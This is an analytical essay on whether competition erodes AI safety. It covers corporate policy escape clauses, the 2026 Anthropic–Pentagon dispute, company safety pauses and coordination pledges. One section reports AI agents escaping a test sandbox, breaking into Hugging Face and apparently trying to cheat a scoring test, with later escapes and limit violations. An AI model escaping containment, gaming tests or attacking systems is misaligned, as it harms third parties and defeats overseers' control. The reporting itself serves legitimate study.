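Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival, the case that worries people most. The model by Armstrong and his colleagues would predict this, because in it a developer's caution depends on how far ahead it is.

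The change loosened some commitments but added others. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with safety goals against which it will grade itself. The policy version of July 8, 2026 still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The old pledge may have been weaker than it seemed, because a company that can rewrite its policy can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it hurts its business.

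Other companies have similar escape clauses. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

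Such clauses are reasonable in one respect, because if anyone can already download a model that helps make a weapon, strict protections on a second model prevent little extra harm. But the clauses also let one careless company lower the standard for the rest. If three companies each promised to stay a little safer than their least careful rival, a bad release by one would allow the other two to relax.

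### The Pentagon finds another supplier

A customer can use competition between suppliers to get a restriction lifted. In early 2026, Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks under a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's January strategy required suppliers to accept "any lawful use", and on February 24 he gave Anthropic until the end of the week to agree.

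Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth said he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally meant for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks.

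Altman said that OpenAI's agreement contained the same two limits. But OpenAI had accepted all lawful uses, and the published wording prohibited use in autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The limit was therefore only as strong as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump ordered the department to revise four months later. Anthropic had wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not change on its own.

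Altman soon admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", though he said he had been trying to calm the dispute, not win business. Within days, the company added stronger wording on domestic surveillance. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned and said that the questions of surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

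Before the deadline, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this could work only if none of them knew where the others stood.

Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. By the end of September, Anthropic and five other companies had signed a safety accord with Trump.

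The dispute is strong evidence that one supplier has difficulty imposing a limit on its own, because the Pentagon found a replacement within a day. It is also evidence that competition does not fully determine what companies do, because Anthropic gave up the contract and risked losing far more business. The supply-chain label could have driven away other customers that work for the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

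In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

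OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several reasons for the incident. The company's training had rewarded some kinds of cheating, the test included tasks that may have been impossible, and the agents seldom gave up. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards of its public products to the test, and it was not running the software that monitors a model's written reasoning. It does not list haste or competition as a cause.

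OpenAI's later checks support the third step of the argument, that weaker checks lead to accidents. The tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. The monitoring OpenAI introduced afterwards would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The reason those checks were missing is harder to establish. A company in a hurry might leave them out to save staff time and computing power, but a company with no rivals might also leave them out of an internal test because it trusted the isolation, which OpenAI says it had tested. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late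 May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. They fixed the faults they knew about, and the tests resumed within days. A deadline or poor communication could explain the quick restart.

The outside investigation cannot settle the claim about competition. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13, and did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review, complains that the company's report contains no reasoning by its employees. That reasoning would be needed to find out whether anyone had felt pressed for time. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs led to such behaviour. To test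 the claim about competition, they would also have to ask who set the schedule and whether anyone proposed a delay. Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation in the United States to publish as much as it did.

The episode also shows how long it can take to identify an attacker when machines act without orders. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until July 20. Hugging Face did not retaliate, and its chief executive praised OpenAI for helping with the investigation. A defence ministry that found an intruder in its networks during a crisis might not wait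 a week for an explanation. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer.

Anthropic had accidents similar to OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests that dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters. These cases make it less likely that one company's culture explains the problem, but they don't show that competition caused it, because two companies can make the same mistake without racing each other.

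### When companies stopped

If competition made it impossible to slow down, none of the following would have happened:

- In July, OpenAI paused a model it had not yet released after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).
- In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.
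- In a post on August 31, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models.
- Later that month, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

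OpenAI said that the August measures came at significant cost and delayed its research. These cases show that a company can stop while its rivals continue.

They fit much better with a weaker claim, that competition wears down a company's checks until an accident makes the danger obvious. Most of the pauses came after a company's own models had got out of control. OpenAI paused in August partly because it was also worried about the hacking skills of its next model, Astra. The best counterexample is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because a test revealed the problem before the public could use the model. But that decision came after three months of embarrassing incidents, and nobody can know whether OpenAI would have shelved the same model in June.

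Meta is another partial exception. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, though no accident at Meta had been reported. He said this while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful.

Even a company that paused for two weeks after every serious incident could still develop its models much faster than safety researchers would like, since two weeks is only about 4% of a year. Learning from accidents works only if the early ones are small. A company can apologise to Hugging Face and improve its monitoring, but a military might not get a second chance after its first serious error in a crisis.

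### Calls to slow down together

Some employees wanted their companies to go further. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. On September 12, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

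Anthropic committed to only one of the three steps, admitting evaluators, without waiting for others, and Altman promised to match it. Admitting evaluators does not in itself slow a company down, and slowing down was left to agreements that did not yet exist. This fits the models by Fudenberg and Koh, in which firms hold back if they can see that their rivals are doing the same. Evaluators could help companies see whether their rivals are holding back, so the promise may be a useful start. But chief executives who say they need an agreement to slow down are also saying that competition makes them go faster than they think is wise.

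That admission counts as some evidence, but it is also convenient for the people making it, because a chief executive who blames rivals does not have to explain why his own company went ahead.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, according to the Associated Press and NDTV Profit. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These measures could help provide the checks that were missing in July, if auditors can see internal tests and are free to report what they find. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, and Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

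### Does slowing down protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that leading AI companies want rules that would hold back their competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge the next month and said the aim was to regulate open models, which anyone can download, out of existence. Both spoke before the incidents of 2026, which gave Anthropic's warnings more support. Both also had interests of their own, since Sacks was defending the administration's opposition to state laws and Meta had released open models.

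Their suspicion has a sound economic basis. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because such agreements can raise prices and leave customers with worse products. Fixed costs also favour large companies. An audit that costs $10 million is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that earns $50 million.

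The danger can be real even if a leading company benefits from regulation, and the effect on smaller rivals depends on the rule. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would restrain the leaders and let others catch up. Anthropic recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which is at least not what a company would ask for if its main aim were to keep them out. But restraining only the leaders would also shrink their lead, leaving them less room to be careful.
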